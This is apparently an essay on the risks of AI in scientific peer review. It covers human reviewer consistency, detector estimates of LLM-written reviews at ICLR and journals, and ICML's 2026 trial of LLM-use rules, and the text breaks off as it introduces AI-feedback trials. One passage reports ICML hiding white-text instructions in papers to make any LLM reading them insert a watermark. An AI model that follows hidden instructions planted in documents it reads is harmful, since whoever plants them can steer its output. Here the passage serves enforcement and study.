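# The risks of letting AI evaluate scientific research

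## What scientific evaluation does and how AI entered it

Scientific evaluation means deciding which research is sound, which of it matters and what other people can build on. Most of it happens through peer review, in which researchers read unpublished work by others in their field and report on it to an editor or committee. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of that reading. These are AI systems trained on text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, that can read a paper and write about it. Researchers also use LLMs to write papers and run experiments. The worry is that when the LLM that produced a paper misses a flaw, the LLM reviewing the paper will miss it too. Judging how serious this worry is requires knowing what peer review does, and how well, when people do all the work.

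### How a paper is judged

*The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (2026) describes how journals usually evaluate manuscripts. An editor checks that the manuscript fits the journal and meets its formal standards, then invites reviewers, who read it independently and recommend for or against publication. If the paper looks like a candidate for publication, the editor sends it back for revision, perhaps more than once, before making the final decision.

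Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Thousands of papers arrive by one deadline and go through review together. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 process at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Authors submitted anonymized papers in late May. Nearly every paper received at least three reviews, each with a written report and an overall score. In August the authors saw the reviews and had a week to respond. The reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their scores. An area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, summarized the discussion and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across area chairs, and four program chairs made the final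 decisions. By the end of September the conference had accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, about a quarter.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) works in much the same way. In 2026, its reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The conference required many of them to review because they had submitted papers themselves.

### Four jobs in one report

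A single review should catch errors, help the editor or area chair select papers, and help the authors improve their work. Other people, including those who will never check the work themselves, also use the resulting decision to judge what they can rely on.

These jobs call for different skills. *Content and communication*, an article on feedback about scientific writing, separates the gatekeeping function of peer review from the improving function because a reviewer who can tell a weak study from a strong one may still be poor at showing its authors how to present it. Selection also determines who receives resources as well as which knowledge counts as certified, as Boudreau (2026) notes in an overview of experiments on peer review.

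*The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) reports that editors and publishers long insisted that peer review was never meant to detect errors or fraud, while other people have come to expect it to. Readers who take "peer-reviewed" to mean that a paper was checked for errors may therefore be relying on checks that no reviewer made.

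So the claim that an AI system reviews papers well means little unless we know which job it does well. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, distinguishes an AI system's ability to give authors useful feedback from its ability to find a fatal flaw, and its agreement with existing reviews from its ability to make a reliable decision.

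### How well people do it

AI should be compared with human reviewers rather than an ideal one, since both fall short of the ideal. The clearest evidence on how well human reviewers catch errors comes from a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three test papers, each with nine major methodological errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some of them then received training, which helped only slightly, and the averages for the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0. The trial covered only one journal in one field, but its results set a low standard for AI to match.

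The best evidence on selection comes from a pair of experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees working independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment. Most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those.

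The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers and got nearly the same result. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 49.5% in 2014. Committees choosing at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 35% of papers and rejected roughly 77% of each other's choices. Human committees therefore do better than chance, though by less than most authors would hope. Some of the disagreement was over papers that could fairly have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for papers that area chairs had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. The committees disagreed more about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight, and only three were on both lists.

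To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each score into a judgement shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's opinion of that paper. Once they had removed general harshness, shared judgement and personal opinion each made up about half of what was left. They also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Scores correlated with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. The two chairs concluded that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers and bad at recognizing good ones, which is plausible, although they acknowledge that citations are a rough measure of worth.

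The most common test of an AI reviewer is whether it reaches the same verdict as the conference did, but a different committee might have reached a different verdict. Two reviews can also reach the same verdict while naming entirely different problems, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Why a second reader helps

The text of reviews shows that reviewers of the same paper usually criticize different things, which scores alone don't show. Fiske and Fogg (1990) examined more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to journals of the American Psychological Association. Two reviewers of the same manuscript usually had no critical point in common. They seldom contradicted each other, but wrote about different parts of the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found much the same in reviews of recent papers in *Nature* and its sister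 journals, where pairs of human reviewers overlapped on about 3% of their criticisms.

The philosopher of science Carole Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) that reviewers can have good reasons to disagree, whereas many researchers who study peer review have seen low agreement as a scandal. She observes that an editor may choose one reviewer for statistics and another for knowledge of the subject, and so has no reason to expect them to say the same thing. Even reviewers with similar training can reasonably differ over what would make a paper novel or significant. She grants that when agreement is low, a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it happens to get. In her view, it was still unknown how much of the disagreement is reasonable and how much is arbitrary, and the NeurIPS experiments do not settle the question.

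Suppose, using the *BMJ* figures, that each reviewer finds three of nine serious errors. Three reviewers will catch all nine between them if they find different errors, but only three if they find the same ones. Real panels fall somewhere in between. When reviewers find the same errors, the editor will probably feel more confident than before because the reports agree. Averaging reviewers' scores is usually better than relying on one opinion, because one reviewer's undue harshness can offset another's undue leniency. But averaging won't correct the scores if the same well-written introduction has misled all three reviewers.

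Evaluators are independent if learning where one went wrong gives little clue to where the next one will. People are never fully independent, since they attend the same graduate schools and follow the same fashions. Reviewers who consult the same software have one more thing in common. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a discussion paper in the journal *Management Science*, warns that when reviewers privately rely on similar LLMs, their errors become correlated and the journal loses the independent judgement it was counting on. The editor has little way of knowing this, because the reports still come in under different names.

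An AI reviewer could be made consistent, which would address the NeurIPS lottery, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and make the same mistakes. If some errors are unavoidable, they argue, it may be better for those errors to vary, so that no one type of paper loses out every time. An author who gets an unlucky panel can now try another conference, but if that conference used the same AI system, the same system would review the paper again.

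### More papers than reviewers can read

Conferences turned to AI because they ran short of human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The conference needed 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs to judge the 2026 papers. Over the same three years, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730.

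Submissions to the journal *Management Science* also rose by 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. *Fighting Fire with Fire* explains how a rise of this size can become an emergency. When a journal's reviewers are nearly fully occupied, a few more submissions cause a large increase in delay, as a few more cars do on a crowded road. The editor must then let authors wait longer, use fewer reviewers, or accept that each reviewer will spend less time on the paper.

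The complaints make the damage that growth itself does to decisions sound more certain than it is. NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between its consistency experiments in 2014 and 2021, and the second experiment found no obvious loss of consistency, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change. But the papers reviewed in 2021 were written before ChatGPT came into wide use.

AI accounts for some of the recent growth, but nobody knows exactly how much. Wang and colleagues describe a study of the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared. Much of the increase was in manuscripts that a commercial detector scored as heavily AI-assisted, but the study covered only one journal and relied on one detector. A much larger study, of 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before review), estimated that researchers who adopted LLMs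 increased their output by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive. Critics replied that the method would show an increase even if LLMs had no effect, because it tends to count people as adopters when their output is already rising.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that search the literature, propose ideas, run experiments, and write and review manuscripts. These agents are LLMs that can use software tools and work through many steps alone. One such system, FARS, produced 166 complete machine learning papers on 67 topics, with code and experimental logs. A project in economics reported more than 400 AI-generated papers in two months. Reviewers who assessed 140 of the FARS papers gave them a mean score of 3.17 on a conference-style scale, and only 11.4% averaged six or higher. But somebody has to read a weak paper to find out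 that it is weak, and producing one now takes much less work than reading it properly.

### From polishing to deciding

A reviewer with too many papers can delegate a little or a lot of the work to an LLM, and conferences differ in how much they allow. ICML, a large machine learning conference, had two policies for 2026. Under the more permissive one, reviewers could use an LLM to polish text they had written themselves and to help them understand the paper and related work. They could not ask it to assess the paper's quality, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or outline or write the review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compares conference rules and reports that ICLR, another large machine learning conference, allowed LLMs for writing reviews in 2026, while NeurIPS prohibited them for core reviewing tasks in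 2025.

Using an LLM to polish a review should leave the reviewer's judgement unchanged. Using one to help understand the paper is harder to classify, because a reviewer who starts from an LLM's summary may examine only what the summary covers. If an LLM drafts the criticisms, it chooses what is wrong with the paper, and the reviewer at most edits the list. If it also scores the paper, it turns those criticisms into a verdict that area chairs can compare across papers. The final step is to let the LLM decide whether to accept the paper.

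A review is LLM-assisted if it comes from a person who used an LLM for some of the reviewing. If an LLM wrote the whole text, the review is AI-generated. One detector classified about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

Conferences have also begun to openly delegate reviewing work to AI. At ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to nearly 19,000 reviews, and reviewers revised about 5,000 of them in response. The AAAI-26 conference used an AI reviewer, a system that produces a complete review. All 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track received human reviews and a labeled AI review, which gave no score or recommendation.

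Not letting an AI reviewer assign a score limits its formal authority, but perhaps not its influence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) summarizes survey responses in which participants in the AAAI pilot warned that the AI reviews could mislead reviewers and decision-makers. A senior committee member who is short of time may give a confident, well-organized criticism more weight than it was meant to have.

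Wang and colleagues argue that success at one level of authority does not justify moving to the next. The same caution applies when an AI system checks a proof or reads the results of an experiment that another AI system ran. The decision to hand over a particular job should depend on how well the AI does it compared with the people who do it now, and on how independent its evaluation is of the other evaluators and of the system that produced the work. An AI reviewer could be better than most human reviewers and still add almost nothing as the third reader of a paper if the other two had already used it to form their opinions.

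## How many reviews AI writes at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has the best public record of how reviewers use LLMs. It posts reviews and scores online for both accepted and rejected papers, so anyone can compare reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones. Several groups have done so, and their estimates of the share of reviews that involve an LLM range from about 6% to 63%, depending on the year, the detector and what they counted.

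### Counting words across a whole conference

The earliest of these estimates, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), examined word use across many reviews rather than trying to identify individual AI-written ones. It found that certain adjectives had suddenly become more common in reviews for ICLR 2024. "Meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, and "intricate" 11.2 times. A jump of that size across thousands of reviews needs an explanation, even though finding "meticulous" in one review proves little, since the reviewer may simply like the word.

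To turn word counts into an estimate, the researchers took reviews from before ChatGPT and had an LLM review papers under the same instructions. They measured how often each adjective occurs in the human sentences and in the LLM sentences. They then treated the new reviews as a mixture in which an unknown fraction α of the sentences came from an LLM. The probability of a sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x), where P describes human writing and Q describes LLM writing. The estimate is the α that makes the observed adjectives most probable. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences and 2% of the new sentences, α is about 10%. The real calculation uses all the adjectives at once.

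By this method, LLMs wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. At ICLR, the figure was 10.6% of sentences. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those where the reviewer reported low confidence, which is consistent with reviewers using LLMs when they are rushed and unsure of the subject.

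*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that the method's errors were below 2.4% on mixtures of human and LLM reviews in known proportions, and that proofreading alone could not explain the rise. But the method can't distinguish between a tenth of reviewers generating their entire review and every reviewer generating a few sentences. Liang and colleagues worked with sentences partly because they thought it unlikely that anyone would generate an entire review, an assumption that now looks wrong.

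### Classifying single reviews

The other approach is to run each review through a detector, a program that judges whether an LLM wrote a text. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, did this for all 28,028 reviews at ICLR 2024 using GPTZero, a commercial detector. They counted 4,887 reviews as LLM-assisted because GPTZero gave a probability below 50% that a person had written them. GPTZero had also flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, which must have been mistakes, so they subtracted that rate and estimated that 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews were LLM-assisted. Nearly half of all submissions had at least one such review.

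They call 15.8% a lower bound because they made no correction for LLM-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. However, it is a lower bound only under their definition of "LLM-assisted". When they counted only reviews for which GPTZero put the probability of human writing below 5%, the estimate fell by about half, to just over 7%.

The best-known figure came a year and a half later. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that some reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission were AI-generated and offered a bounty to anyone who would analyze the conference's reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, did the analysis. In the company's report, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reported that 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated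 and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

Pangram's detector sorts texts into five categories: fully human, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated. As a control, the company ran it on all the ICLR reviews from 2022. It wrongly labeled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. It labeled none as fully AI-generated. If those rates still hold, almost none of the 21% are fully human reviews that the detector mislabeled.

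Pangram has an interest in the answer, and Emi's post closes by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But outside evidence supports the control test. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on human reviews from 2017 or earlier. It flagged none of them, though they warn that some may have been in its training data. The control test could not show how Pangram treats reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished, because hardly any existed in 2022.

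### Polished reviews

To find out, Saha and colleagues built a collection of 50,156 reviews of known origin. They started with 3,499 human reviews and had LLMs produce alternatives. The LLMs wrote some from the paper alone, expanded others from a person's main points, and only polished the rest. For the polished set, the LLM saw only the human review and was told to preserve its content, and the researchers discarded any result that was more than a quarter longer than the original.

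Even under these conditions, Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI and GPTZero labeled 3.4%, although both could have chosen "mixed". Pangram's rate varied from 0.5% to 5.5% depending on which LLM polished the reviews. Real reviewers are less careful. If they attach the paper, set a generous word limit or forget to forbid new content, the LLM tends to add points of its own, and Pangram labeled about 20% of such reviews as AI. When an LLM expanded a person's points into a full review, Pangram labeled over 90% as AI.

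Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% for ICLR 2026 probably includes reviews of mixed authorship. That seems right, but careful polishing can explain only a small part of the 21%. If every reviewer had written their own review and had an LLM polish it carefully, Pangram would have mislabeled about 2,300 reviews as AI-written, or 4,200 at the rate for the worst LLM, far fewer than the 15,899 it reported. Reviews that an LLM expanded matter more, because the LLM wrote their text but the reviewer may have decided what was wrong with the paper. The 21% is therefore better evidence of how often LLMs wrote the text of reviews than of how often they judged the research.

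Pangram also mislabeled 74.7% of the carefully polished reviews as human, so the estimate that over half of ICLR reviews had some AI involvement may well be too low.

An error rate that barely matters for a conference-wide estimate can be unacceptable when someone's reputation depends on it. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, and Saha and colleagues point out that wrongly flagging 3% of them would mean 2,250 false accusations of misconduct. Those accusations would probably affect people writing in a second language most, because they have the most reason to ask AI to polish their writing. Older detectors were much worse for non-native speakers. Most of the seven that Liang describes misclassified more than half of a set of their English-test essays as AI-generated.

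A reviewer who wants to cheat can buy software that rewrites LLM text to look human. In tests by Saha and colleagues, one such tool cut the share of fully AI-generated reviews that Pangram labeled as AI from 100% to 44.6%, though Pangram called most of the others mixed. GPTZero was more accurate on those reviews, but it also labeled 65.6% of the honestly polished reviews as AI after the tool had rewritten them. A detector's label is a reason to look at a review more closely, not proof that the reviewer cheated.

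Conferences can get firmer evidence by hiding instructions for LLMs in the papers they send to reviewers. ICML 2026 did this in white text, telling any LLM that read the file to include a hidden watermark in its review. This method catches only reviewers who give the LLM the file, but the organizers can calculate how often the watermark would appear by chance.

### The counts for ICLR 2027

The newest figures come from *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026). LLMs wrote the paper's code and text under human supervision. Gusev collected 125,850 reviews for ICLR 2027 in November 2026, eight days after they became public, and ran two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on them and on reviews from earlier years. The table compares the results with the other estimates.

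| ICLR | Word frequencies (share of sentences) | GPTZero (LLM-assisted reviews) | Pangram (fully AI-generated reviews) | MELD (flagged reviews) | GigaCheck (flagged reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.6% | 15.8% | – | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | – | – | 21% | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | – | – | – | 62.7% | 16.8% |

Much of the apparent rise from 15.8% for 2024 to 21% for 2026 and 62.7% for 2027 comes from the use of different detectors. The 2024 figure, from GPTZero, includes reviews of mixed authorship. The 2026 figure, from Pangram, leaves out reviews it judged to be only edited by AI, while the 2027 figure, from MELD, counts both generated and edited text. For 2024, three detectors covered much the same reviews, and the highest figure is more than twice the lowest.

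Even a single detector's figures over time are hard to interpret, because MELD and GigaCheck show different trends. MELD's estimate of LLM use has more than tripled since 2025, while GigaCheck's has hardly changed. Gusev set both thresholds so that each detector flags only 0.1% of reviews from before 2023, so neither should often mistake an ordinary human review for an LLM's. But MELD flagged all 5,000 reviews that five LLMs had written from the paper alone and 39.5% of polished human reviews, while GigaCheck flagged 65.6% of the LLM-written reviews and 7.7% of the polished ones.

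An increase in LLM polishing that only MELD detects would not fully explain why MELD flags so many more reviews than GigaCheck. Suppose LLMs had written or polished every review for ICLR 2027. For MELD to flag 62.7% of them, LLMs would have to have written about 38% and polished the rest. GigaCheck should then have flagged about 30%, but it flagged 16.8%. The mismatch is larger if people wrote some of the reviews unaided. So at least one of the detectors behaves differently on real reviews than it did in the tests, perhaps because reviewers use other LLMs and prompts. Gusev raises another possibility, that MELD's training data included the older reviews used to set the threshold, which would make its recent rates too high. MELD's developers trained it on peer reviews but did not name the sources.

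Part of this uncertainty matters less because the conference has grown. GigaCheck flagged a nearly constant share of reviews, but the number it flagged rose from about 5,500 in the 2025 sample to 21,000 in the 2027 sample. By either detector's count, authors now receive far more reviews with signs of LLM writing than they did two years ago.

### What happens to the paper

Russo Latona and colleagues compared LLM-assisted and human reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and found that scores in the LLM-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an LLM-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the LLM-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

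To study acceptance, the researchers matched each of 2,580 papers that had exactly one LLM-assisted review with a paper on a similar subject that had none. The papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of the scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an LLM-assisted 8 might be matched with one whose three human reviews scored it 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an LLM-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of a 73.6% acceptance rate.

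The study is careful, but ICLR did not randomly assign reviewers to use an LLM. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who have an LLM write their review may know less about the subject or be readier to give the benefit of the doubt, and might have scored generously anyway. The same objection applies to Emi, who also found higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement and inferred that reviewers were using AI to judge papers as well as to write the text. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that earlier informal analyses had found AI reviews harsher than human ones. A small average increase in scores also doesn't help every paper. The same commentary describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram had labeled fully AI-generated.

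In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS were longer than other reviews, with a larger share of the text summarizing the paper and less discussion of its originality. To identify these reviews, they adapted a word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues had not designed for single texts, so their classification is probably rough.

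### How ICLR responded

Before the 2026 reviews came in, ICLR had told reviewers that they must disclose any use of an LLM and were responsible for whatever they submitted. After the complaints began, ICLR (2025) announced on November 19 how it would enforce these rules. It would use detectors to choose which reviews to examine more closely, and area chairs and senior area chairs would identify the bad ones. Authors could confidentially send the chairs evidence of false claims or invented references. Reviewers who submitted very poor reviews of this kind could have their own papers rejected.

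The organizers focused on false statements so that they didn't have to prove who wrote what. An area chair can check whether a reference exists. This approach does little about accurate, bland reviews written entirely by an LLM, which are probably the more common problem.

ICLR added requirements for 2027. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their original assessment, in their own words, and their exchanges with the LLM. The policy treats it as misrepresentation to write the original assessment with AI or to submit a final review that departs substantially from it. The organizers suggest that reviewers consider submitting the original assessment instead of using an LLM. Every paper submitted for 2027 must also include a section on AI use, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*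 (2026).

This is better than relying on detectors, because it collects evidence of the reviewer's judgement, which no detector can supply. It also means that a review flagged by MELD in 2027 may have followed the rules. But it depends on reviewers being honest. Kim and colleagues report that 22.5% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers who were forbidden to use LLMs said they had used one anyway, and a reviewer willing to do that can also leave a disclosure box empty.

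### Outside machine learning

Machine learning researchers were early users of LLMs, so their conferences may not represent the rest of science. Liang and colleagues found no significant sign of ChatGPT use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals in the first months after its release, when signs of it were already appearing in reviews for AI conferences.

The share of reviews flagged as AI-written has since risen at other journals, as it did at the conferences. Gusev ran the same two detectors on published reviews from five sources in physics, medicine, biology and geoscience. In 2019–2023 neither detector flagged more than 3% at any of them. In 2024–2026 MELD flagged 31.4% at the PLOS journals and GigaCheck flagged 22.9%. At F1000Research and its sister platforms, they flagged 29.3% and 22.5%. The rates were lower at *BMC Medicine* (16.9% and 12.9%, through 2025), the geoscience publisher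 Copernicus (21.3% and 6.9%) and the physics publisher SciPost (11.5% and 3.1%). The detectors again give different rates, but both show a rise at all five sources.

These journals publish their reviews, in most cases only for accepted papers. Reviewers may use LLMs differently when they expect their reports to be published, and outsiders cannot run the same count on journals that keep reviews confidential.

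## The ICML 2026 trial of rules on AI use

People who choose to have an LLM help with their reviews may differ from those who don't, so comparing their reviews can't isolate the LLM's effect. A randomized trial can avoid this problem, and ICML ran one on its own reviewing process in 2026. Kim and colleagues found that the rule a reviewer was assigned made almost no difference to papers' scores or chances of acceptance. But the trial randomized the rules rather than LLM use itself, and many reviewers broke the rules.

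### Who reviewed under which rule

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, then adopted two rules for 2026. The conservative rule kept the ban, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use LLMs to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* presents the two rules as a compromise between reviewers who already worked with AI and authors who did not want their papers fed to it.

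Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, and did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required any of those authors who also reviewed to be willing to follow the ban themselves. Among reviewers asked for a preference, 16.2% wanted the ban, 33.9% wanted the permissive rule and 49.9% would accept either. Because so many were flexible, ICML could place 63.0% of its reviewers under the ban without imposing it on anyone who had asked for the permissive rule.

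Kim and colleagues moved a random tenth (1,686) of the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive rule. They also randomized some of the flexible reviewers, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. Because 940 papers received at least one review from each of these two groups, they could compare reviews of the same paper written under different rules.

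The researchers recorded each paper's final decision and scores, along with the reviewers' confidence and the length of their reviews. Area chairs also rated the quality of reviews from 0 to 6. Since some area chairs rate more harshly than others, the researchers converted each rating to the number of standard deviations above or below that area chair's average, capped at 2.5 in either direction.

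### Almost no difference in scores or decisions

The table compares the papers that the researchers moved to the ban with those they left under the permissive rule.

| Outcome | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Mean quality rating (standardized) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

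The differences in acceptance rate, mean score and mean confidence are all small enough to be due to chance. With this many papers, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rate is about two percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance. In a comparison of reviews of the same paper, average scores differed by only 0.002 points.

Reviews were longer under the permissive rule, by about 7% in the comparison of papers and 5.5% in the comparison of reviewers. The evidence that they were better is weak. The quality difference of 0.08 appeared only in the comparison of papers, though the comparison of reviewers was too imprecise to rule out a gain of that size. Adjusting for length cut the difference to 0.04, so area chairs may simply have been rewarding length. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which evaluators gave higher ratings to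 reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

### How far reviewers followed the rules

In July 2026, after the decisions, 1,486 reviewers and area chairs answered an anonymous survey. Among reviewers barred from using an LLM, 22.5% admitted using one anyway. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule explicitly forbade. About a quarter had asked an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had used one to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

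Some of this came from the difficulty of telling permitted uses from prohibited ones. Under the permissive rule, 40.7% of respondents had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the rule did not explicitly address. A reviewer might ask an LLM to explain a proof in order to understand the paper, but if the LLM replies that the third step does not follow, it has also supplied a criticism. Respondents who thought some of their use might have been inappropriate often blamed their workload or said they had been unsure what the rule allowed. One admitted that an LLM had sometimes influenced their final judgement.

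The survey reached only a small fraction of the program committee, and ICML excluded people it had caught breaking the ban. Reviewers with the conference's top award were overrepresented, but reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the estimated rates of rule-breaking.

Two other measures of LLM use, the hidden watermark that ICML put in the papers and the commercial detector Pangram, give very different levels. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group of randomized reviewers.

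| Sign of LLM use | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the watermark | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey respondents who said they used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Pangram rarely mistakes unaided human writing for AI, so its results suggest that more than 22.5% of reviewers under the ban used an LLM in some way. Some may have done so through a grammar checker, which the ban excused if the use was inadvertent. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classed only 59.0% of reviews as human-written.

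The watermark gives the lowest figures because it was easy to avoid. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it consisted of two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000, and that a reviewer who rewrote the LLM's answer might remove them. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

It still exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. A person checked every case, and the organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban. ICML deleted the reviews. It also rejected 497 papers because the person reviewing on behalf of their authors had broken the ban, which punished co-authors who may have known nothing about it. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were enforcing an agreement, not judging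 the reviews' quality.

ICML's ban reduced LLM use. Use was lower under the ban by every measure in the table, and the Pangram figures compare reviewers who were randomly assigned to a rule. Baumann and colleagues call ICML's policy impossible to enforce, and they are right if enforcement means catching most violations. But many reviewers will follow a rule that they could probably break without being caught. In the survey, 61.7% of reviewers who had not used an LLM and explained why gave compliance with the policy as a reason.

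### What the near-zero effect can bear

The trial is good evidence that a conference's choice between these two rules will have little effect on average scores or the acceptance rate. It is much weaker evidence about how LLMs affect reviews, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because it compared the two rules rather than reviewing with and without LLMs.

The comparison of reviewers at ICML could have missed an effect as large as the one at ICLR 2024, where LLM-assisted reviews were more generous by 0.14 points, or about 0.08 points on ICML's shorter scale. If using an LLM really does raise scores by that much, the expected difference between the two rules can be roughly calculated from the gap in LLM use. In the survey, use was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive rule, which would raise average scores there by about 0.05 points. By Pangram's figures, the gap was only 13 percentage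 points, which would raise them by about 0.01 points. Both differences are smaller than the comparison's margin of error of 0.07 points.

Papers that ICML moved to the ban had only reviewers under the ban, but papers under the permissive rule could have a mix of reviewers under both rules, which further diluted the comparison of papers. Kim and colleagues found similar results whatever the share of permissive-rule reviewers on a paper.

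More important, neither rule allowed an LLM to judge the paper. The trial mostly compared reviewers who had LLM help with reading and writing against reviewers who were supposed to have none. Some reviewers in both groups probably let an LLM judge the paper anyway, but this was against the rules, and the trial did not randomly assign who did it. The result is therefore not evidence that letting an LLM decide what is wrong with a paper is harmless.

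ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, and 46.9% of the 160 who answered the survey had used one for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use had used it to synthesize the reviewers' views. So an LLM may have helped to weigh the reviews of some papers whose reviewers had all worked without one.

The choice of rule could also have affected which papers were accepted, even though the acceptance rate did not change. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 aimed for the same acceptance rate, yet each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. ICML reviewed each paper under only one rule, so nobody knows whether the decision would have been different under the other. If LLMs had led reviewers to favor well-written papers over original ones, or to overlook the same kind of error, the averages could still have been the same. Detecting such effects would require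 papers with known flaws, like those in the *BMJ* trial, or two sets of reviews for each paper.

The survey shows why conferences shouldn't rely on reviewers' own impressions. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 76.2% believed that doing so had improved their reviews. If improvements large enough for an area chair to notice were that common, the ratings should have differed more than they did. The 76.3% who said they had saved time may well be right, but the trial did not measure how long reviewing took.

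### Trials that give reviewers an AI tool

An experiment can create a sharper contrast by supplying the AI itself. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), using the system that suggested improvements to reviews at ICLR 2025. They split the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. That gave 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls.

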